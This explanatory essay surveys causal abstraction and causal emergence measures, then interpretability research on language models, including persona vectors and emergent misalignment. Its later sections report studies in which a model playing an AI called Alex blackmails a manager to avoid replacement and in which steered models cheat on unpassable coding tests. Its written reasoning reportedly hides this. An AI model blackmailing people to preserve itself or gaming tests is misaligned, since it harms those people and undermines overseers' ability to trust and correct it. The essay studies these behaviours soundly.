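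A real system will rarely pass every test. If a network matches a simple algorithm on every input except one, then strictly speaking it carries out a slightly different algorithm that includes the error. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons why we might still say that it runs the simple algorithm and makes a mistake. The simple algorithm may predict new cases better, or a larger system may treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it. The same question arises when the cash register's total wraps around, because we could say that it is making an addition error or that it is doing clock arithmetic correctly.

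### When the information is spread out

So far, each number in the algorithm has had its own part of the network, but this is rarely true of trained networks. Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within each pair, "same" or "different", is alike for both pairs. A pair of diamonds matches a pair of smiling faces because the objects within each pair are the same. Two pairs that each contain different objects also match.

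An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the answers. Neural networks have learned to do the task in general, though some psychologists doubted that they could. In earlier work, Geiger and other researchers looked inside such a network for groups of units that held the two intermediate answers, and found none. They did find the answers after rotating the axes they used to describe the units' activity.

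The adding network shows how rotation can help. Suppose one unit holds (x + y) + z and another holds (x + y) − z. Neither unit alone holds x + y, but half their sum is x + y, and half their difference is z. The units hold 6 and 0 on the input (1, 2, 3), and 15 and 3 on (4, 5, 6). To insert x + y = 9 from the second input into the first while leaving z at 3, we set the units to 12 and 6. If the network's output is the first unit's value, we get 12, as predicted.

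Rotation can also make a hypothesis too easy to confirm. Suppose a network keeps x, y and z in three separate units and adds all three only at the last step. If we rotate the axes for x and y by 45 degrees, one new axis measures x + y (apart from a constant factor), and copying its value passes every test of the hypothesis that the network computes x + y first. Most people would deny that it does. One can reply that the network does contain x + y, since the last step uses no other fact about x and y. Either way, if we allow rotations, the test can't distinguish this network from one that adds x and y first.

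### What if any map will do?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if we allow every possible map. Nearly any network then passes for any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer of the network.
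- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network is big enough, and has enough layers, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

These are mild requirements. The second, for example, almost certainly holds for an untrained language model with random connection strengths, if we ignore rounding.

Roughly, the result holds because each input leaves the network in a different state. A huge codebook can therefore list which input produced each state and what values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. To change one variable, we look up a network state that would lead to the output the algorithm requires. The network passes the test, but the algorithm's computation is in the codebook, as it was in the list of temperatures for the rock.

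Such a map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps and tested them on new examples. For the task with two pairs, the most flexible maps scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random connection strengths. They also tested language models on sentences in which two friends find something and one gives it to the other. The model has to name the friend who receives it, and the hypothesis was that it tracks the order in which the names appear. The flexible maps scored nearly 100 per cent on models with random connection strengths, and they also fitted the hypothesis well to two small trained models that never learned to do the task.

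Flexible maps didn't always succeed. On the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. The score stayed at around 50 per cent, about what guessing would give. They suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough. The theorem shows that a match exists, and the experiments show that researchers can sometimes find one even when the network can't do the task.

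### Which maps should we allow?

Many researchers allow only *linear* maps, such as rotations, which can mix units by adding and subtracting multiples of them but can't contain a codebook. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps scored badly on a model with 410 million connection strengths before it was trained, and approached a perfect score only as it learned the task. Linear maps also worked less well in later layers of the network trained on two pairs, so they seemed to show where it held the intermediate answers. With flexible maps, that difference between layers disappeared.

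But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and networks may not store everything linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols by encoding each symbol in the direction of a pattern of activity and the symbol's position in the pattern's size, so no rotation separates one position from another. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss what such a network is doing, but if we allow all maps, we will find whatever we look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they don't claim to have solved it.

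Another option is to allow complicated maps but penalize them for their complexity, much as counting the length of the codebook can close the loophole in Dennett's test for real patterns. Researchers who trained programs to read information out of networks proposed similar penalties but never agreed on how large they should be. Some philosophers would instead accept only "natural" parts, or use an independent theory to decide what each part represents.

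Geiger and colleagues are more permissive. They are willing to say that a system implements an algorithm under any map that passes, because the map shows how to control the system. But they deny that every such claim is a good explanation. One of their examples is a circuit for the task with two pairs. One gate checks whether the first pair match, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No gate checks the second pair. We can still work out "the second pair match" from the two gates, since it is true exactly when their outputs agree. But to set it to "false" from outside, we have to rewire the second gate so that it always gives the opposite of the first, rather than just fix a value.

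They think the best reason to prefer one map to another is that it predicts what the system will do in new cases. If a child solves the task by checking each pair and comparing the answers, she should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down. They cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, in which linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Turkish lira.

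This seems the best of the proposed restrictions, because a codebook has no entry for an input that its author didn't foresee. If we choose a map for the adding network using only numbers below 100, "half the sum of the two units" still makes a definite prediction for 5,000, which we can check. The restriction isn't enough on its own, since Sutter and colleagues found flexible maps that worked on new examples of the same kind. The new cases have to differ from the old ones in a way that matters, and deciding which differences matter requires some knowledge of the system.

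### Can a coarser description contain more information?

We can use causal abstraction to test whether a simple model matches a detailed one, but not to decide which of several matching models is best. In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a way to score them, and the scores seemed to show that a higher level can have more causal power than the level below it. Hoel called this "causal emergence" in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016).

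The score is *effective information*. We set the system to each of its states equally often and see which state comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the next state gives us, on average, about the state we chose:

effective information = H(next state) − H(next state, given the state we set).

H is the average uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes.

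Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it goes to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3 each, and from state 4 it always stays there. If we start the system in each state a quarter of the time, the four next states are equally likely, so the first term is 2 bits. Three-quarters of the time we start it in state 1, 2 or 3, which leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state. The second term is therefore 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits, and the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

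Now we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, A. This leaves two states, A and 4, and neither ever changes into the other. If we set each of them half of the time, we can always tell from the next state which one we chose, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser model seems to contain more information about causes and effects than the detailed model we made it from.

Hoel's post *now published my new theory of emergence*, on The Intrinsic Perspective, compares this gain with the error correction that lets a phone work over a noisy connection. In the four-state system, the random movement among states 1, 2 and 3 is noise, which we can ignore once we group those states as A. Computer engineers similarly count a range of voltages as 1.

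### Where does the extra information come from?

The two calculations use different experiments. In the merged model, we set state A half of the time and state 4 half of the time. To set A, we have to put the real system into state 1, 2 or 3. If we choose each of these equally often, we set states 1 to 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2.

If we use these probabilities for the detailed model too, the next state has 1.79 bits of uncertainty before we know what we set and 0.79 bits afterwards. The difference is exactly 1 bit, the same as for the merged model.

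| Probability of setting states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Detailed model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The gain came from changing the experiment, not the level of description. Merging states only discards distinctions, so a merged model can never contain more information than the detailed one when both describe the same experiment.

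The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson criticised the larger claim made by Hoel and his colleagues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*. He takes them to be claiming that reductionism is false because large systems can contain causal information that isn't reducible to causal information about their parts. Hoel replied in The Intrinsic Perspective's *a primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory. In the four-state system, at least, the detailed model contains all the information once we set its states in the same way.

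Hoel can still defend choosing the probabilities separately at each level. To find out what a light switch does, we compare "up" with "down" without giving more weight to the position that more arrangements of atoms can produce. This is a sensible way to design an experiment, but the result then shows only that A and 4 are the states worth comparing, not that A has a power that states 1, 2 and 3 lack. Someone with only the detailed model could have discovered the same thing by looking for the most informative experiment.

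Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee raised a different objection in *Causal Emergence* (2022), arguing that interventions on Hoel's merged states can be seriously ambiguous. The ambiguity is harmless in the example above, because states 1, 2 and 3 all behave alike. But suppose state 3 leads to state 4 one time in ten, and to each of 1, 2 and 3 with probability 0.3. Setting the system to A now has different effects depending on which of the three states we choose, just as raising total cholesterol did depending on how it was done. Yet merging the three states still raises effective information from 0.73 to 0.89 bits, so the ambiguous variable scores higher on the measure.

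They also objected that the result can depend on whether we merge states before or after leaving out an intermediate step. For example, suppose state 1 always stays as it is, 2 always leads to 3, 3 always leads to 4, and 4 stays. If we merge the first three states into A, the system leaves A with probability 1/3 at each step, so in the merged model the probability that it has left after two steps is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. If we first work out where each state leads in two steps and only then merge, the probability is 2/3, because both 2 and 3 will have reached 4. This example only illustrates the problem, since maximizing effective information wouldn't lead us to merge these particular states.

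### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory. The new score combines two quantities:

- *Determinism* is high if each state has few possible next states.
- *Specificity* is high if different states lead to different next states.

He adds the two, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts 1. For a model with n states, the result equals the effective information divided by log₂ n, the most a model of that size could have.

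In the four-state system, the detailed model scores 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 and the merged model scores 1/1 = 1. If we set the detailed states with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, the detailed model scores 1/2, which is still lower than the merged model's score of 1. Hoel can therefore say that causal emergence no longer depends on choosing different experiments for the two levels, although he still recommends setting the states of each level equally often.

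But the gain now has another source. Both models contain 1 bit of information, and the detailed model scores less because it has four states and could have contained 2 bits. Suppose a switch always stays where it is, and a fair coin beside it is tossed at every step. The switch and coin together have four states and score 0.5, while the switch alone scores 1. By this measure, adding an irrelevant coin and then ignoring it produces causal emergence. Hoel says that the gain consists of reduced uncertainty, so this result isn't an error, but it is hard to see it as evidence that the switch has gained any power.

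Results from other measures fit this interpretation. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) compares many measures of how strongly a cause influences its effect, and reports that higher levels often score better when the lower level is noisy. The only exception it found was overall effective information calculated using the probabilities with which the states naturally occur. In that case both levels describe the same data, so no gain is possible.

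In the new theory, Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He merges states a few at a time and records how much each step adds to the score. The higher level therefore doesn't exclude the lower one, whereas it seemed to in the first version, which reversed Kim's exclusion argument. If many steps contribute, he calls the system complex. He also discards merged states that would distort the system's behaviour, which helps with Eberhardt and Lee's objection about ambiguity.

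Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this from one series of steps to every possible way of merging the states. They keep a description only if it scores higher than every more detailed description it could have come from. One example system has a starting state, two states that form a loop and two possible end states. There are 52 ways to group these five states, and only five of those groupings add anything. The grouping into start, loop and end adds the most.

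Jansma and Hoel say that the new version answers earlier mathematical criticisms, and it does answer the complaint that emergence depends on setting all states equally often. However, they no longer discard merged states that distort the system's behaviour, because they found that discarding them made little difference to their results. In the system where state 3 sometimes leads to state 4, their score would still favour merging states 1, 2 and 3, so the ambiguity returns.

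The method also requires us to know every transition probability, and the number of groupings grows quickly with the number of states. Eight states have 4,140 groupings, and 15 have more than a billion. Jansma and Hoel use a shortcut for systems of up to 40 states, but a row of ten coins has 1,024 states.

### Is the whole more than the sum of its parts?

Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2020. It compares a feature of the whole system, V, with the parts taken one at a time. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, give the basic version as

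Ψ = (information V has about its own future) − (sum of the information each part has about V's future).

If Ψ is positive, V is emergent in the sense that its current value predicts its future value better than the parts do separately. For example, suppose ten birds each carry a red or a blue tag, and V is whether the number of red tags is odd. If the tags keep changing but V stays the same, V's current value gives 1 bit of information about its future value. One bird's tag gives no information about V, so Ψ is 1 bit.

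However, Ψ counts shared information several times. Suppose the birds also fly together, either north or south, and we include their direction in V. V now has 2 bits of information about its future. Each bird has 1 bit, since its direction is also the flock's, so the sum for ten birds is 10 bits and Ψ is −8. With more birds, Ψ is lower still. The odd number of red tags is as emergent as before, but Ψ doesn't detect it.

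Sas and colleagues correct this by adding back what the sum has counted more than once. All ten birds share 1 bit, which the sum counts ten times, so adding it back nine times raises Ψ from −8 to 1. Further corrections deal with information that only some parts share, but they need more computing. Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure shared information, although Sas and colleagues say the available methods tend to give similar results.

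A positive Ψ doesn't contradict reductionism, because Ψ treats each part separately. Someone who can see all ten tags at once can predict V perfectly.

### Does the description need any help from below?

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth call a higher-level process *dynamically independent* if, once we know its past, the past of the parts doesn't help us predict what it will do next. This is very close to the information closure that Rosas and colleagues defined in "Software in the natural world". Researchers can measure how far a description falls short of dynamical independence.

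Hoel objects that both Ψ and dynamical independence rely on what a system happens to do. If each component in a ring copies its neighbour and all of them have been at 0 since the start, the records show no information passing between them. But if someone set one of them to 1, the next would copy it, so each component does affect its neighbour.

"Software in the natural world" also defines *computational closure*. We group all pasts of a process that lead to the same predictions, and these groups are the states of the smallest machine that predicts the process as well as possible. We make one such machine for the detailed process and another for the coarser one. The coarser description is computationally closed if we can get the second machine from the first by merging states.

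Computational closure alone doesn't guarantee good predictions. Suppose a device tosses each coin one step before revealing it. Someone who sees only the revealed coins can do no better than give heads and tails equal odds, so a machine with a single state describes what they see. Merging all the states of the detailed machine produces this single-state machine, so the description is computationally closed. Yet someone who can see the hidden coin knows the next result for certain.

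Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that the trivial description, which merges every state into one, also passes tests of closure. Hoel likewise complains that such tests show only that a description is valid, not that it contributes anything. That is true, but validity matters more to someone who wants to predict a system without looking at its parts. In the example where state 3 sometimes leads to 4, we would merge the first three states if we went by effective information, while a test of closure correctly shows that merging them would lose information about what happens next.

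Liu and Zhang conclude that we should always specify which property a coarser description is meant to improve and which coarse-graining is used. In one example, they reduce two networks from 450 points to nine, and all three of their measures of how well connected a network is rise for one network and fall for the other. The measures in the table below can give conflicting results for the same system without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things.

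| Measure | What it asks | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal abstraction | Do interventions on the detailed and simple models give matching results? | Both models, a limit on the allowed maps, and the ability to intervene | Almost any network passes for any algorithm if every map is allowed |
| Effective information | How much does the next state reveal about the state we set? | All transition probabilities and a choice of how often to set each state | The gain disappears if both levels describe the same experiment |
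| Causal Emergence 2.0 | Which ways of merging states make causes and effects less uncertain? | All transition probabilities for a small system | Ignoring irrelevant noise counts as a gain |
| Information decomposition (Ψ) | Does a feature predict itself better than the separate parts do? | Records of the parts, a chosen feature and, for the corrected version, a measure of shared information | The uncorrected version misses emergence in large systems with much shared information |
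| Dynamical independence | Do the parts help to predict the higher level once we know its own past? | Records of both levels, or a model of them | Trivial descriptions pass, and records may not reveal causes |
| Computational closure | Can we get the coarser process's machine by merging states of the detailed one? | The smallest predictive machine for each level | A description can pass and still predict much worse than the parts would |

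## What do language models show about wants built from arithmetic?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and people often describe its behaviour in terms of traits, emotions and wants. Researchers can test whether these descriptions are any good, because they can record every calculation inside the model, as they could with the 6502 processor, and see what happens when they change the calculations.

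### From text to the next token

A language model turns each *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer brings in numbers from earlier tokens, multiplies by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The layer's output numbers are called its *activations*. From the last layer's activations, the model calculates a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

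Suppose a tiny model has two activations, 1 and 2, which serve as the scores for "yes" and "no". Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, so the probability of "yes" is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or about 27 per cent. If we add 2 to the first activation, the probability rises to e³/(e³ + e²), or about 73 per cent. Researchers call this kind of intervention *steering*. In a real model, they add a list of thousands of numbers, often at a middle layer.

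Training sets a language model's weights. A program compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next in a text, and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. The program repeats this over a vast amount of text, and developers then train the model further to give the kinds of answers they want. The developers may hope the model will act helpfully, but nobody writes a want into the weights, just as nobody wrote a rule about glasses into the toy network that learned to reach for them. Arbesman, who writes about complex technology, quotes OpenAI's description of AI as "grown more than designed". Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms* points out that we can inspect every component of such a model without understanding how they work together.

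### Were the new abilities emergent?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small language models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

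Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If mistakes are independent, the share of correct answers is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Answers with all ten tokens right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
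| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 50 to 80 per cent adds only 11 percentage points to the share of fully correct answers, but raising it from 80 to 95 adds another 49. Giving credit for each correct token would make the same improvement look gradual. The jump still matters to someone who needs the whole sum to be right, but it isn't evidence that anything changed suddenly inside the model. According to Krakauer and colleagues, other researchers doubt that smoother scores remove every jump.

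Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a real jump in ability wouldn't be enough for emergence. A program that lacks its last loop may fail every test until someone adds the loop, and nobody would call the result emergent. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the word for new abilities that come with a simpler description of what happens inside the network, one that predicts its behaviour without the individual weights. This is close to what we have called a closed description. On this view, even a gradual improvement could be emergent. McKenzie says that nobody has established whether sudden change is necessary or sufficient for emergence.

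Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible example of emergence in a small model that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The model's activations contained a representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. The researchers who trained it reported that changing this representation changed the moves it predicted. But Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model relies on the representation, and they cite a later claim that the apparent picture of the board was a large "bag of heuristics".

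The order in a gas comes from its many simple parts, whereas the order in a trained network may come largely from the text it was trained on. A model that just absorbed every pattern in that text would not need a simpler internal description. This is a reason to look inside the network rather than rely on test scores, and researchers have done so for traits, emotions and preferences. For each finding, we can ask whether the description predicts new cases, whether changing the internal state changes behaviour as expected, and whether the result holds when the wording changes.

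### Traits as directions

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as a difference between two averages. To find one for flattery, we can proceed as follows:

1. Tell the model to flatter people, ask it some questions and record its activations as it answers.
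2. Tell it not to flatter people and record its activations again.
3. Average each set of activations and subtract the second average from the first.

If the average activations are (5, 1) for flattering answers and (2, 1) for the others, subtracting them gives the vector (3, 0). We can then use the first activation to guess whether a new answer is flattering, or add a multiple of the vector to make flattery more likely. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues also used such vectors to predict and control personality changes caused by further training on a narrow task. This is better evidence than using a vector to sort the answers it was computed from.

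Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried the method on 53 traits in two openly available models. A language model rated how strongly each answer showed a trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. They called the remaining traits "intractable".

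| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner, such as empathy (17) | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable | 6 natural, 10 steerable, 1 intractable |
| General, such as sarcasm (19) | 3 natural, 16 steerable | 7 natural, 7 steerable, 4 intractable |
| Teaching, such as patience (8) | 6 natural, 2 steerable | 7 natural, 1 steerable |
| Working on tasks, such as being goal-oriented (9) | 9 natural | 9 natural |

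(One general trait is missing for gpt-oss-20b, because it refused to produce the examples of "evil" answers that the method needs.)

How easily a trait can be adjusted may differ between models. The same six therapist traits were natural in both models, and a psychologist had marked all six as desirable without seeing the results. Zeng and colleagues conclude that, by default, models show the traits that training favoured.

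The evidence is weakest for "goal-oriented", the trait that sounds closest to having wants. A trait that already scores 90 can rise by only 10 points, so adding the vector is a weak test of whether it controls the trait, and subtracting it would be a better one. The questions also asked the model how it would proceed with a task, so they didn't test what it does when working on one. And gpt-oss-20b rated the answers, including its own, although its ratings followed much the same pattern as another model's when Zeng and colleagues compared them on three traits.

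*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes using vectors for traits such as altruism to steer models playing strategic games. The models' rhetoric sometimes diverged from their strategy, so a vector that makes a model talk about sharing might not make it share. Adding and subtracting a vector also had unequal effects, so altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line.

### From insecure code to villains

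Persona vectors help explain an odd result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. After they trained a model further on code with security holes, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called *emergent misalignment*. The effect mostly disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

"The model learned to act like someone who means harm" predicts the difference between the two cases, because a teacher who shows students insecure code doesn't mean harm. "The model learned to write insecure code" doesn't predict it, because the code was the same in both.

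If that description is right, the effect shouldn't depend on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that bad examples in many other fields had the same effect, and that a small amount of harmless training, even on unrelated material, could reverse it. It also identifies a "toxic persona" feature in the activations, which sometimes revealed misalignment caused by a training method before it appeared in the model's sampled answers.

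Interventions support the same description. In the experiments in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers found a small set of directions in a model before the harmful training began. They then tried several changes:

| Intervention | Rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful training alone | 27.7% |
| Removing these directions from the activations throughout the training | 0.0% |
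| Removing them from the weight updates instead | 26.6% |
| Adding them to the original model, with no harmful training | Up to 45.4% |

The harmful training therefore seems to work through a state that the model could already be in. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such states. In four openly available models, they found that adding a single feature could raise the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 per cent, and that steering misaligned models away from such a feature brought them nearly back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

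This is strong evidence for a broad tendency. The description predicts the effects of new kinds of training, and several groups have changed the behaviour by changing activations. The evidence for a want is weaker. A model that gives nasty answers about both marriage and money may have a consistent manner without pursuing any particular outcome. To find a want, we'd have to see the model pursue the same outcome by different means.

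### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic came closer to testing this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, and calculated a vector for each emotion from the model's activations.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that all their pain is gone after taking some Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit of the message, so that the dose rises from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, makes the "terrified" vector more active in later layers.

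In another test, the model plays an AI system called Alex at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that a manager named Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers measured how often the model tried to blackmail Kyle.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

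The added vectors were small, about a twentieth of the usual size of the activations. Adding a little anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because Alex told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. We might expect the same of a furious person.

Steering also affected how often the model cheated on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The rate rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as steering went from strongly against "desperate" to strongly towards it. Among six versions of the blackmail story, those in which "desperate" was more active tended to produce more blackmail.

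The blackmail results, however, come from an early version of the model. The released version never blackmailed anyone in this story, because it too often identified the story as a test. The 72 per cent figure shows that the state can affect the behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often the released version would blackmail a real manager.

The "desperate" vector also isn't a want by itself, because it is more like the urgency of thirst than the idea of water. The story supplies the goal of avoiding replacement, and the vector affects what Alex will do to reach it. The researchers also didn't find a lasting state like the toy network's "drink" unit. The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A classifier trained to find a character's lasting emotion did well on conversations like its training data, but the ordinary documents that activated it most had little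 emotional content. The model can still look back at earlier tokens, so it may recover a character's state when needed.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to calling these states "functional emotions". Fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in the model, which goes through the same fixed steps for every token. They add that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

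The point about consistency seems weak, since a model could have similar functions without working as a brain does, and Goldenberg and Gross themselves say that an emotion needn't be biological. Their demand for evidence about processing is fairer. A model's processing steps are fixed, but how much it draws on each earlier token depends on its activations, so researchers could check whether the "afraid" representation makes the model draw more on threatening parts of the text. Whether we call this an emotion matters less for the question of wants, because a representation of the concept of desperation steers behaviour if it makes blackmail three times as common.

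### Does a model have preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices were consistent with one another. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders.

They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

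P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, including choices the researchers had set aside for testing. Larger models also contradicted themselves less. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, a quarter of the time. The largest models did this less than 1 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. So the utilities also predict answers that weren't used to calculate them, but those answers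 are only what the models say they would do.

The most widely discussed result was about human lives. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, seemed to value one life in Japan as much as roughly ten in the United States. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this by fitting a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is e^(0.46/a). With a = 1 this is about 1.6, and with a = 0.2 it is about 10. A rate of ten can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it slightly favours one country and hardly responds to the number of lives. Neither is reassuring, but they are different faults.

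Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested GPT-4o on the same countries with two scales. On a four-point scale, it had to favour one country's people, and its answers produced a ranking of countries. A five-point scale added "No preference", and GPT-4o chose that option for every pair. The ranking may therefore only show how the model answers when it isn't allowed to be neutral, just as someone offered two identical cups may always take the one on the right without preferring it.

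We can't conclude that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because "No preference" may be an answer it learned to give in training. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny valuing some lives more than others if asked outright. To decide between the two scales, we would need to test which better predicts the model's behavior in another setting, such as dividing medical supplies between two countries. Khan and colleagues retested only the comparison of countries, so their result doesn't apply to most of the 500 outcomes.

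But their other experiments suggest a wider problem. They gave five leading models 180 survey questions, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. A better comparison would be how far the same changes shift human answers, since people's answers also depend on how a survey is laid out.

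Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an intervention on Claude. They had it choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. They then added an emotion vector while the model read the names of half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, the model would go from choosing an activity half of the time to choosing it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". This is some of the best evidence that a model has an internal state that works like the value of an option. But the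 model only had to answer A or B, so we don't know how hard it would work to get the activity it picked.

### Whose wants are they?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot says it has thought of an object and invites the user to guess it in twenty questions. The chatbot hasn't settled on an object, so if the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, it may name a different object each time, and all of them may fit its earlier replies. On this view, a model maintains many possible characters at once, and a statement such as "I don't want you to switch me off" is a line that one of them might say.

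Much of the later evidence fits this. The emotion vectors in Claude work nearly the same way for the user, the assistant and people in stories. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait vectors by describing a character called Alex who means to cause harm, without giving the model any instructions about its own behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats even the usual helpful assistant as a character that a model can drift away from. When Khan and colleagues asked models to judge job applications as a hiring manager, an applicant or a careers adviser, some of the models' preferences changed with the role.

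Some people conclude from this that the wants aren't real. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that a model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever shapes the character also shapes what the model does. This seems right because, unlike an actor who plays a thief without stealing anything, a model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends the manager a real threat.

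The role-play view changes what we should predict. If Alex wants to avoid replacement only because of the story, a different story should remove the want. If the want belongs to something that outlasts the story, it should reappear when the model plays a tutor or a travel agent and has some way to act on it. Changing the role in this way is a stricter version of the rewording test, and none of the studies above does it for a particular goal. They give good evidence of tendencies that last across topics and of states that steer a character's choices within a scene, but much less evidence of a goal that a model keeps whatever role it plays.

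None of these experiments tests whether a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does, and Goldenberg and Gross don't require feeling for an emotion to count as functional. Models learn mostly from text written by people, who often describe their feelings, so we should expect a model to write "I'm afraid" in suitable places whether or not it feels fear. A model's writing may not reveal its functional state either. In one programming task, steering Claude towards "desperate" raised its rate of cheating from 30 to 100 per cent, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.
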